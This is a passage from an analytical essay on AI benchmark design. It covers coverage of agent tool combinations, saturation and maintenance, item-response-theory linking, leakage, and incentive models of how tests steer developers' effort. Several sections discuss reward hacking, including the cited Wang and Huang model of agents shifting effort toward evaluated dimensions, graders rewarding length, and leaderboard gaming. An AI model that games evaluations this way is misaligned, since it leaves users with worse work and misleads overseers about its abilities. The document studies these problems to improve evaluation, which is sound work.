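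Agents create a further problem, because a failure may occur only when an agent combines two particular tools. An agent might correctly read a calendar and send emails, but put the wrong time zone in an invitation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) analyses how quickly the number of such combinations outgrows an evaluation budget.

They divide the quality of an agent's work into separate dimensions. Each tool adds at least one dimension, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more, such as whether the agent passes the right information from one to the other. With *T* tools, there are *T*(*T* − 1)/2 pairs. If a share α of them interact, the number of dimensions is at least

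*N* = *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2.

Wang and Huang then assume that testing each dimension costs at least a fixed amount, so the number of tested dimensions cannot grow faster than the budget. The total number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, so if spending grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions tested tends to zero (Proposition 2). Wang and Huang use this result in a model of where AI systems direct their effort, which a later section discusses.

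Suppose half of all pairs interact and the evaluation budget covers tests for three dimensions per tool. The last column instead assumes that each tool interacts with only five others, however many tools there are.

| Tools | Dimensions, half of pairs interacting | Dimensions tested | Share tested | Share tested, five partners per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.5 | 30 | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 115 | 60 | 52% | 86% |
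| 40 | 430 | 120 | 28% | 86% |
| 80 | 1,660 | 240 | 14% | 86% |

To test 92% of the dimensions with 40 tools, the evaluator would need about 397 tests, 13 times as many as with ten tools.

The result therefore depends on α staying constant as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang argue that α cannot be zero, because combining tools would then have no benefit, but α could shrink steadily without reaching zero. A new calendar tool may interact with email and maps but not with most of the other 77. In that case, a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can keep coverage constant. The proposition also counts every dimension equally, so 28% coverage could include most of what users do if they rely on a few common combinations.

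### Testing many pairs in one run

Each dimension also may not need its own share of the budget. Software engineers use combinatorial testing to check many combinations at once. For example, an evaluator could divide 40 tools into eight groups of five and write one task for each of the 28 pairs of groups, requiring all ten tools in the pair. Together, the 28 tasks would include all 780 pairs of tools, which would take 780 runs to test separately.

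If each task uses only ten tools, the number of runs still grows with roughly the square of the number of tools. With 80 tools, this design needs 120 runs. Proposition 2 therefore still holds in the long run, but each run covers so many more pairs that coverage could remain high for any number of tools an agent is likely to have.

A serious weakness of combinatorial testing is that a failed run does not show which pair caused the failure. In the 28-run design, two tools from different groups appear together in only one run. If that run fails and all the others pass, any of 25 pairs could be responsible, and finding the right one would take about five or six more runs with fewer tools.

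Agents make this much harder because they also fail at random. An agent that uses each tool correctly 95% of the time will get through a ten-tool task without an error only 60% of the time, so about 11 of the 28 runs would fail even if no pair of tools caused trouble. Some real faults would also go unnoticed. If a pair causes a failure in 30% of the runs that include it, the evaluator needs nine repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating the whole design nine times would take 252 runs, still far fewer than testing every pair separately, but the evaluator would have to distinguish that fault from the random failures.

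Checking intermediate steps makes faults easier to locate. A test could record whether the calendar returned the right time and whether the invitation contained it, as well as whether the meeting took place. These checks take work to write, which offsets some of the savings from combining the runs. Wang and Huang similarly object that a single score for a whole run provides only one dimension of feedback, however many interactions the run involves. A developer can learn from 28 such scores that something is wrong, but needs more detailed results to know what to fix.

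## Keeping coverage current as models and uses change

A benchmark suite may cover its target population well at release and poorly two years later, even though its items have not changed. Coverage decays in four ways, and each needs a different fix.

| What changes | What an evaluator sees | What restores coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Models solve nearly all the items (saturation) | Leading models have high scores too close to tell apart | Harder items in the same cell |
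| Items leak into training data | A model does much better on published items than on new ones of the same kind | Fresh items, kept hidden |
| People's uses change | Usage records no longer match the cell weights | New weights, and new items if the requests themselves have changed |
| Systems gain new abilities | Requests or incident reports fit no existing cell | A new cell |

Uses can change without any change in the technology. A benchmark developer interviewed in *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pointed to the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy, which an older test of harmful health content would miss. Categories can also change in meaning. The targets and vocabulary of hate speech change, for example, so a label can become wrong even though the text is the same.

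The parts of a benchmark seldom all saturate at once, and this changes what a ranking measures. Suppose a suite weights English and Swahili equally, and the leading models score 97–98% in English but 50% to 75% in Swahili. Their order then depends almost entirely on their Swahili scores, even though the two languages have equal weight.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best model on each leaderboard with the fifth best. If the gap between the two is *R* standard errors, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The paper classes an index of 0.7 or more as high, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold. The share with high saturation was 42.9%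 among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the study calculated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, it treated a benchmark of *n* items as if it had only √*n*. On a 1,000-item test with scores near 90%, the top five models therefore count as highly saturated if they are within 4.5 points of each other. With the usual formula, the limit would be 0.8 points. Using the full *n* moved 82% of the benchmarks to a different saturation band, out of five, but left their order much the same (rank correlation 0.92). The index also ignores the level of the scores, so a benchmark where the top five models score 30% looks as saturated as one where they score 98%. The study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many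 are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that hiding the test items does not prevent saturation, but only four of their benchmarks had hidden items, far too few to rule out a substantial effect. Hiding items protects against leakage, but a model that has really improved will solve hidden items too. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which could explain the difference.

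Tests of agents can become too easy within months. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that set as nearly saturated. As this happened, the estimates became more sensitive to the method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical model that lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but affected older ones less.

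### A maintenance cycle

The evaluator first checks whether the target population has changed by comparing the cell weights with recent usage records and looking for requests or incidents that fit no cell. If only the cells' shares of usage have changed, the evaluator can reweight the existing scores. New kinds of request require new test items, some of which can come from incident reports.

The evaluator can then move existing items that every model passes to a small set that checks whether later versions lose an ability. Leaked items need replacing. Items that every model fails need checking before they count as hard, because some are broken. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI examined tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked benchmark, and found many whose tests rejected correct solutions.

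A benchmark can rotate its hidden items on a schedule. For example, a suite might have 1,000 hidden items in four blocks of 250, and each year publish the oldest block and write a new one. Each item then stays hidden for four years, after which outsiders can check its quality. Consecutive versions share 750 items, but versions four years apart share none, so comparing those requires linking them through the versions in between. If each yearly link has an independent error of 1 point, four links together have an error of 2 points.

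Finally, the evaluator publishes the new version with a record of what changed and why, as METR did with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR added tasks that had since passed its quality checks, and altered or removed others that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. It also switched testing software, which makes it harder to tell how much of any change in a model's estimate came from the changes to the tasks. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the original version, so the other 19 have results only on the old scale. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still lists both versions and links to the code and data.

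Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to set the conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark when they design it. For example, a rule might require harder items in a cell once its top five models have scored within two standard errors of each other for two cycles. Without such a rule, a maintainer could choose which items to replace after seeing which models they favour.

### Auditing for defects

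Agent tasks break more easily than exam questions because several parts have to be consistent with each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software settings, and prompts it to find contradictions. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that annotators and nine subject experts had already reviewed, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution read another. A second task required molecules in a standard chemical notation, but the grading script checked for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

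Those 12 defects include only what the audit found, so they cannot show how many it missed. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a better check because experts had separately revised 17 of 50 tasks to correct 24 faults. The best single model found 13 of the 24, and five models together found 20. Several of the researchers work at Phylo, the company that the revised tasks came from, but they describe the revisions as independent of BenchGuard.

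Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38. At that rate, auditing 4,000 tasks would cost about $1,150, but people would also have to sort some 30,000 findings, including duplicates. Tu and colleagues sorted 272 findings in under an hour, so sorting 30,000 at the same pace would take nearly three working weeks. It is also unclear how many of the extra findings are false alarms, since the experts' revisions may not have caught every fault.

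Correcting ScienceAgentBench raised some scores and lowered others. Even a repair that adds no items therefore needs a new version number.

### Refreshed and fixed benchmarks

Some benchmarks replace their questions continuously. A model cannot have memorised questions that are newer than its training data, and the makers can raise the difficulty as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular refreshes, but their statistical analysis did not test whether refreshing works. They rely on examples such as Dynabench, a benchmark that keeps collecting new items.

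A fixed benchmark lets anyone repeat an old result exactly, compare a new model with one that is no longer available, or notice that an ability has disappeared. It is also much cheaper. A refreshed benchmark loses most of these advantages unless its versions share some items or models.

Refreshing can also distort coverage. New material is easiest to find on news sites, in programming contests and in public software projects, so a suite that draws on them every month will gradually fill up with news and programming. Quotas for each cell would prevent this, although cells with little new material may then have to be refreshed less often.

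*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, keeping a bank of items of known difficulty and adding to it only when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing items. A search procedure then generates prompts that the model passes about half the time, and a panel of reference models answers these prompts so that their difficulty can be placed on the existing scale. This extends the range of difficulty within the categories the bank already covers, but it does not reveal missing categories.

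### Putting two versions on one scale

Suppose a system scores 80% on version 1 of a suite and 65% on version 2. Each version has 100 items, 50 of which appear in both. The system gets 40 of the 50 shared items right each time, but only 25 of the 50 new ones. The unchanged result on the shared items suggests that the system's ability is the same and that the new items are harder than the ones they replaced.

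The one-parameter form of item response theory, which Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty, turns this into numbers. A model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty *b* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ)).

In practice, a program estimates every θ and *b* together from the full table of right and wrong answers. The example can be worked by hand if all the version 1 items have the same difficulty, which can be set to 0. An 80% success rate then gives θ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The system solves half of the new items, and the formula gives 50% when difficulty equals ability, so the new items have a difficulty of 1.39. The same two difficulties predict the scores of other models.

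| System | Version 1 | Shared items | New items | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| The example | 80% | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Stronger | 95% | 95% | 83% | 89% |

Adding 15 points to every version 2 score would be wrong, because the strongest system loses only 6 points. A new system that scores 74% on version 2 looks worse than the old score of 80%, but its ability is about 1.86, so it would have scored about 86% on version 1. These figures are rough, since a score of 80% on 50 shared items has a standard error of nearly 6 points. A real link between the versions needs more shared items and results from several models.

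Evaluators can also link two versions of a benchmark by running the same models on both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that this is much easier than with human examinees, because every model can answer every item. Epoch AI, a research group, uses such overlaps to place 41 benchmarks on one scale, its Capabilities Index, even though few models have been tested on all of them. An index like this can track progress after individual benchmarks saturate, but it reduces each model to one number, so it cannot show which languages or modalities have improved.

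*Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, adapts a method from school testing that keeps the difficulties of shared questions, called anchors, fixed as a suite grows. With 100 anchors from each dataset, the method predicted models' full scores to within 2–3 points. The anchors had to represent the whole range of questions; errors were much larger when they were only the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. The method ranked models only slightly better than 100 random questions from each dataset did (rank correlation 0.94 against 0.91).

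Their method also needed many reference models. On one of their two suites, 25 gave unstable results and about 100 were necessary. Running 100 models once on a 100-task agent benchmark would cost $18,400 at the average price of the agent runs described earlier. Sun and colleagues used 12 models for most benchmarks, but ran each item up to 32 times. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that these methods were designed for human test results, while AI benchmarks tend to have many items and few models, often with similar abilities.

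Scores on two versions of a real benchmark may not differ by a constant factor. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's old and new time horizons for seven models. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, plotting the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old would give a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a tenfold difference between two models on the old version becomes roughly a 16-fold difference on the new one. METR found that its new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. This is compatible with Costa's result, because small changes to individual estimates can still make the overall trend steeper. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models.

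### When shared items leak

A link through shared items fails if models have trained on those items. Suppose a developer releases a model that has the same ability as before, 1.39, but was trained on the shared items. It gets 48 of the 50 shared items right but still only 25 of the 50 new ones. An evaluator who trusts the shared items will estimate its ability as ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.18. If the evaluator then uses this model to calibrate the new items, they will estimate the items' difficulty as 3.18 instead of 1.39.

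The error then spreads to models that never saw the leaked items, so every model appears to have improved. An unexposed model that solves half of the new items will also get an estimated ability of 3.18, equivalent to 96% on version 1 instead of 80%.

Comparing the two groups of items can expose the leak. If the evaluator had already used earlier models to estimate the new items' difficulty at 1.39, a model of ability 3.18 should solve about 86% of them, not 50%. The evaluator can then drop the suspect anchors and estimate the link again from others. It therefore helps to have several separate groups of anchors, and to calibrate new items with models trained before the anchors could have leaked. However, anchors have to stay in use for a long time to be useful, which gives them more time to leak.

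### When an English link misleads

Most models have more results in English than in any other language, so evaluators may estimate the link in English and apply it to every language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether item difficulties carry over between languages, running just over 100 models on MGSM in 11 languages and on Global MMLU in seven. For each language, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchors. They then checked whether the other items became unusually hard or easy in translation, after allowing for the language's overall difficulty.

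On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU items shifted significantly relative to English. With the anchor items included, the shares are about 36% and 24%. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. The shifts changed a model's chance of success by about 38 percentage points on average.

Such shifts can create false progress. In the example above, the new items have a difficulty of 1.39 in English. Suppose their Swahili versions have a difficulty of only 0.7 relative to the shared items, perhaps because the translators worded them more plainly. A model that scored 50% in Swahili on version 1 will score 50% on the shared items and 33% on the new ones, or about 42% overall. The English link converts 42% on version 2 to 58% on version 1, so the model appears to gain 8 points even though it has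 not changed.

Model rankings carried over between languages better than item difficulties did. When Dhar and colleagues chose items using results in one language and scored models in another, the typical rank correlation with the full test was 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for Global MMLU. English anchors may therefore be good enough for ranking models, but measuring progress in a language requires anchors in that language. All the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models might show smaller shifts between languages.

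If version 2 of a benchmark adds a cell for spoken Swahili, no statistical method can link it to version 1, because the old scores contain no information about it. If a system averages 80% over four old cells and scores 30% in the new one, its uniform score falls to 70%, even though the system may not have become worse at anything. The evaluator can publish the four old cells as a continuous series, start a separate series for the new cell, and run older models on the new cell while those models are still available.

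### Who does the upkeep

Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updates his benchmark. He estimates an expiry date for each dataset and treats updating as a recurring cost. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, although they knew about leakage and saturation. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but could not tell whether anyone was using it, and another had trouble obtaining new data for an update.

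The participants who worked in industry checked their own systems with internal tests rather than published benchmarks. They kept revising these tests using user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. A sample of five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common these practices are. But their accounts suggest why public benchmarks go stale: companies pay to keep tests current when the results affect their products, and outsiders usually cannot see what those tests cover.

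Public benchmarks depend on their funders. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, though Epoch AI runs the index independently. METR warns that it may measure new models late or not at all because its capacity is limited.

Keeping a suite current costs more as its coverage grows. Replacing a quarter of a 40,000-item suite each year, at the $50 an item assumed in the section on budgets, would cost $500,000, excluding the cost of running tests. A maintainer with a tenth of that could replace 1,000 items. If the maintainer chose the items that were cheapest to write, most would be English text, and items in the other cells would become outdated until the suite was weighted towards English again. Reserving a fixed share of the upkeep budget for each group of cells would prevent this.

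When nobody pays to maintain a benchmark, researchers often keep using it. Software developers number their releases and announce when they stop supporting them, but Li and colleagues found no comparable system for benchmarks. They suggest that standards bodies such as NIST track which benchmarks people use, and that universities and companies agree on when to retire one. A maintainer without funds could at least put an expiry date on each cell, since heavily used cells such as English coding may stop being useful years before the rest.

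## How test coverage directs developers' effort

Developers use benchmarks to decide what to work on, as well as to measure what they have built. If a published suite tests English programming and leaves out spoken Swahili, a company that wants a high score has a reason to move engineers, data and computing time from Swahili to programming. The standard analysis of this problem is an economics paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. Paying for results on the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

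### Proposition 1 and its premises

Wang and Huang applied this analysis to an AI agent in training. Their Proposition 1 starts from four premises:

1. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers only some of them.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide.

They also assume that effort has diminishing returns, so each extra unit spent on a dimension improves it less than the one before. Finally, they assume that the agent behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight of

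λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)*w* if not.

Here *w* is the dimension's true value, *r* is the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and λ is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the evaluation. This formula is a much stronger assumption than the four premises, which few people would dispute.

According to the proposition, the agent puts no more effort into any untested dimension than the ideal division of the same total effort would. If every dimension gets some effort, the agent puts strictly less into each untested one. The total value of the work is also lower than under the ideal division.

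The proof relies on the ratio of a dimension's weight to its true value, which is 1 − λ for every untested dimension and higher for every tested one. An agent that divides its effort well equalises the weighted return on the last unit of effort across all dimensions. If it put at least the ideal amount into the untested dimensions, it would have to put more than the ideal amount into every tested one to equalise returns, and the total would exceed its budget.

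The mathematics of the 1991 framework also applies when the agent is a developer rather than an AI. The dimensions are then capabilities, the effort is data, computing time and staff, and the evaluation is a benchmark suite. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) apply the framework directly to AI companies in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*.

The analogy is weakest for λ and the budget. Researchers can estimate λ for an AI system by comparing its behaviour with and without the evaluation, but nobody can run a company both ways. A company can also raise more money, and it competes with rivals. Some of its work, such as training on more text, improves many capabilities at once.

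### Four capabilities and 100 units of effort

Suppose four capabilities are equally valuable, with *w* = 1, and a developer has 100 units of effort. Performance on each capability is the square root of the effort spent on it. Half of the developer's motivation comes from the capabilities' value and half from scores, with a reward of 1 for each tested capability. The developer therefore gives a tested capability a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and an untested one a weight of 0.5. With square-root returns, the best strategy is to divide effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, so a tested capability gets four times as much effort as an untested one.

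| Capabilities in the announced test | Effort on each of the four | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20.0 |
| One | 57, 14, 14, 14 | 18.9 |
| Two | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 19.0 |
| Three | 31, 31, 31, 8 | 19.4 |
| All four | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20.0 |

Adding a third capability to the test raises the total value from 19.0 to 19.4, but effort on the capability that is still untested falls from 10 units to about 8. Performance on that capability drops from 3.2 to 2.8, further below the ideal of 5.

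That loss depends on each new test bringing its own reward. Many suites publish a single average, so a new test takes some of the weight from the existing ones. If three tests share the total reward of 2 that two tests had before, effort becomes about 30 for each tested capability and 11 for the untested one, which is a slight gain for the untested one. Broader coverage therefore takes effort from the remaining untested capabilities only if it also makes scores more important to developers overall.

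Covering a capability adds little developer effort if the capability has a tiny weight in the score. If the first three capabilities each carry a reward of 1 and the fourth carries 0.1, developers give the fourth about 9 units of effort, compared with 8 when the suite leaves it out. A single cell in an average over hundreds has a similarly small weight.

In the table, testing nothing works as well as testing everything because the developer always spends 100 units. Suppose instead that the developer can buy as much effort as it likes at a constant price, and that with two tests it still spends 40, 40, 10 and 10 units on the four capabilities. Without tests, it would spend only 10 units on each, for a total value of 12.6. A third test would raise effort on the third capability from 10 to 40 units and leave the fourth at 10.

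Tests take effort from untested work only when the two compete for the same resources. Over a few months, a developer's staff and computing capacity are largely fixed, so tests probably do take effort from untested work. Over several years, a test can attract new spending.

### Announced and secret tests

An evaluator who can test only two of the four capabilities could choose them at random and keep the choice secret. Each capability then has an expected reward of 0.5 and a weight of 0.75. Because the weights are equal, the developer again puts 25 units of effort into each. If the budget can grow, the developer puts 22.5 units into each. This gives the same total value as two announced tests, with 90 units of effort instead of 100.

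Choosing the tested capabilities at random works only if the developer sets its effort before the draw and cannot predict the result. If it learns the result first, it will again divide its effort 40, 40, 10 and 10. If it thinks two of the four capabilities each have a 90% chance of selection and the other two 10%, it will spend about 37 units on each of the likely ones and 13 on each of the others.

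The developer also has to care about its average result, but a company trying to beat a rival may prefer to gamble. Suppose only scores matter to it, and winning takes a combined performance of 12 on the two drawn capabilities. If it puts 25 units into each of the four capabilities, it always scores 10 and loses. If it puts 50 units into each of two capabilities, it scores 14.1 when the evaluator draws that pair, which gives it a one-in-six chance of winning.

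Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, extend the argument by proving that no published, fixed set of tests can guarantee the best outcome if the evaluator does not know about some of the tasks that matter. If the evaluator instead draws one task in secret, the developer does best by preparing for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to come up. It may therefore prepare for tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

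There is also a proven limit on the loss when the developer's beliefs differ from the tasks' true importance. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the developer puts 10% of the probability on the wrong tasks, the loss is at most 40 points. This guarantee is weak, but the actual loss could be much smaller.

The incentive to prepare for unknown tasks also depends on developers overestimating what the evaluator can test. Publishing the number of items in every cell helps readers interpret a score, but it also shows developers which cells are empty. Repeated draws from the task pool also reveal the evaluator's habits. Truong and colleagues suggest using incident reports and coverage audits to keep correcting the pool, so that what developers learn goes out of date.

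Secrecy about what a test will cover can fail even when nobody can predict the selection. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to police patrols. Suppose drivers on ten roads gain $30 by speeding, the fine is $100, and the police can patrol two roads. If the patrols are secret, the expected fine on each road is $20, so drivers speed on all ten. If the police announce the two roads, drivers obey the limit on those two. With four secret patrols, the expected fine rises to $40, and drivers obey the limit on every road. An earlier version of the paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), gives the general rule that secrecy is better when police are plentiful or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding.

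The square-root example does not show this problem because its first unit of effort is always the most productive. A new language may instead require a large investment in recordings and native speakers before a system works at all. If an evaluator secretly draws 40 of 800 cells, each has a 5% chance of selection, so the reward for doing well in a selected cell would have to be at least 20 times the cost of entering it, unless the developer had other reasons to do the work. Spreading the incentive over all 800 cells could leave the expensive ones as neglected as before.

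Lazear draws a similar conclusion for schools. Pupils who find learning difficult do better when they know what is on the exam, while tests for advanced students can be vaguer. An evaluator could announce a few cells that are hard to improve well in advance, such as speech in three neglected languages, and keep only the test items secret. It could then choose at random which of the easier cells to test. Announcing different languages each year would eventually cover more of them, although a developer might stop maintaining a language after its year had passed.

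### Evidence from schools

Research on schools supports the premise that people respond to rewards for scores. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, examined 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two pupils whose earlier test scores were known. Schools punished low-scoring pupils more harshly than high-scoring ones all year, but the gap grew substantially around the time of the tests. It grew only in the grades that took the tests, so a general seasonal change in discipline is unlikely to explain it. The schools appear to have used suspensions to change who took the tests.

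Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt's study of cheating by teachers. They found that stronger incentives for high scores can make some teachers more likely to change answer sheets, obtain exams early or teach the answers to particular questions.

Neither study compares predictable exams with unpredictable ones, so they are not direct evidence for Lazear's rule. They do show that schools may respond to an exam by removing weak pupils from it, which raises the average without improving what any pupil knows. The four-capability example leaves out this kind of response, because in it effort on a tested capability always improves that capability.

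### Unequal costs of improvement

Some capabilities take much less effort to improve than others. Suppose the announced test covers two of the four capabilities, and each unit of effort produces twice as much performance on the untested ones. The developer will then put 25 units into each capability, although the ideal division is 10 for each tested capability and 40 for each untested one. Proposition 1 still holds, but an auditor who only compared effort would see an even split and miss the problem.

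Haupt and colleagues estimated the cost of improving individual items in a collection of standard English tests, using versions of a small model with 4 billion parameters. For about half of the items, the cheapest method was fine-tuning on example answers. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for a third, and more initial training for only 14%. They conclude that a plain average steers companies towards whatever fine-tuning can improve. The estimates for each method rest on only three to nine versions of the model, and costs could be very different for the largest models.

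Their theory also shows how random variation affects incentives. For a single capability with value *w*, the best reward weight is

*w* × *m* / (*m* + ρ*s*),

where *m* measures how easily effort improves the capability, *s* is the variance of its score, and ρ is the developer's dislike of risk. If *m* and ρ*s* are both 1, the best weight is half the capability's value. If *s* falls to a quarter of that level, the best weight rises to 80%. Depth therefore matters for incentives as well as for measurement, because a company has less reason to invest in a cell where its score depends largely on luck. More items reduce the part of *s* that comes from the test, but not the part that comes from unpredictable training runs.

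Developers also differ in how easily they can improve a given capability. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two equally weighted capabilities and two developers, each four times as productive in one capability as in the other, with opposite strengths. In one stable outcome, each developer invests only in its strength. With equal test weights, the industry may therefore cover both capabilities even though no single developer does.

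Raman and colleagues also studied ratings from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) between March 2024 and September 2026. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next releases improved by 4.8 points more in that category. The standard error was about 1.2 points, and the estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

One would expect this pattern if companies work on measured weaknesses. But Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused it, and trailing companies may find improvement easier. All eight categories in the analysis appear on the leaderboard, and English is the only one defined by language, so one cannot tell from the data whether developers neglected anything the leaderboard leaves out.

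### Transfer between capabilities

An untested capability can improve without direct effort if work on a tested one carries over to it. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of effort between one tested and one untested capability, with half its motivation again coming from scores. It puts 80 units into the tested capability and 20 into the other, and the total value is about 5% below the ideal. If half of the effort on either capability also benefits the other, the developer puts all 100 units into the tested one, yet performance on the untested one rises from 4.5 to 7.1 and the gap from the ideal shrinks to about 1.4%. Wang and Huang likewise acknowledge that transfer weakens the distortion, although in general it does not remove it.

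Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a model's missing scores from its other results. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions typically ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

The comparison does not show that effort on one capability improves another. A company with more money may improve many capabilities separately, and developers could have been working on every benchmark in the comparison. The result therefore also provides little evidence about cells that no benchmark covers. A better test would train two versions of one model, with and without extra work on a tested capability, and measure both in untested cells.

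### What customers notice

Developers also lose business when their products work badly, regardless of their benchmark scores. The model represents this with a lower λ. If only a fifth of the developer's motivation comes from scores, announcing tests of two capabilities leads to about 30, 30, 20 and 20 units of effort instead of 40, 40, 10 and 10.

The formula assumes that the part of developers' motivation that doesn't come from test scores matches the true value of each capability, but customers' spending may not match that value. Suppose again that half of the motivation comes from scores, and that users of the fourth capability bring in a tenth as much revenue as users of the others. Its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and it gets about 0.1 units of effort while the third gets 11. Poor communities and speakers of small languages could be in this position. Customers also cannot easily judge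 some kinds of quality, such as whether medical advice was right. Tests change developers' priorities most in cells where customers have little money or cannot recognise a failure.

Usage data do not show how large λ is. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 rating points of the leader received 70% of the traffic the researchers could match on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Customers may have followed the ratings, or may have independently found the same models to be good.

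### Tests that reward the wrong behaviour

This section has so far assumed that a higher score on a tested capability means better performance. But Wang and Huang point out that graders may reward things with no value, such as unnecessary length. Suppose every test in the four-capability example gives as much credit for length as for the capability. With two tests, the developer spends 29 of its 100 units on length and the total value is 16.0. With all four, it spends 50 units on length and the value falls to 14.1. Extending coverage with the same faulty grader therefore makes the product worse, even though it closes every gap in coverage. An evaluator should check a grader before using it in more cells.

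In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) give a possible example of how benchmarks could influence the choice of training text. They trained French and English models on web text selected for its linguistic quality, and deliberately did not favour the educational material that tends to raise benchmark scores. A language model acting as judge preferred their models' writing to that of comparable models, but their models scored lower on benchmarks. A developer guided only by those scores would have had reason to choose different training text.

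The choice of text may not explain the whole difference. In a smaller experiment with English text, Godey and colleagues' best-rated selection and the educational dataset had the two strongest benchmark results. Other parts of the training could have lowered the final scores.

### A game in which the benchmark designer moves first

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies training that raises a benchmark score without improving general capability. In its model, the benchmark's designer first chooses an evaluation procedure, and developers then decide how much benchmark-specific training to do. The developers know how capable all the models are, but the designer does not. Each developer receives a reward that depends on its rank, minus the cost of its training.

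An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no developer can gain by changing its own effort alone. Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible stable outcome is one in which no developer does any benchmark-specific training, so models rank in order of capability. This outcome is stable only if, at every position on the leaderboard, the effort needed to overtake the next model up is at least as great as the benefit of the higher rank.

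To see why nothing else is stable, suppose the second-best developer can spend 1 to overtake the best and gain 10. It does so, the other responds, and both keep training until one gives up. The one that gives up saves money by not training at all. The winner can then train less too, which makes overtaking cheap again.

The paper's theorem is narrower than its abstract, which states that current benchmarks have no equilibrium. The theorem applies only when overtaking is profitable for at least one developer, and it excludes strategies in which developers choose their effort at random. Overtaking is most likely to be profitable when models have nearly equal scores, as on a saturated benchmark or one that is still too hard for all of them.

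The designer can respond with tune-before-test, which gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it. Because returns diminish, further training by a developer then has little effect. Chen and colleagues fitted curves to the results of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. Without tuning by the designer, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking, but after 3,000 steps for every model, changing it would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. The larger figure is only a rough estimate from the fitted curves, but it indicates that a developer would need far more training to overtake another model.

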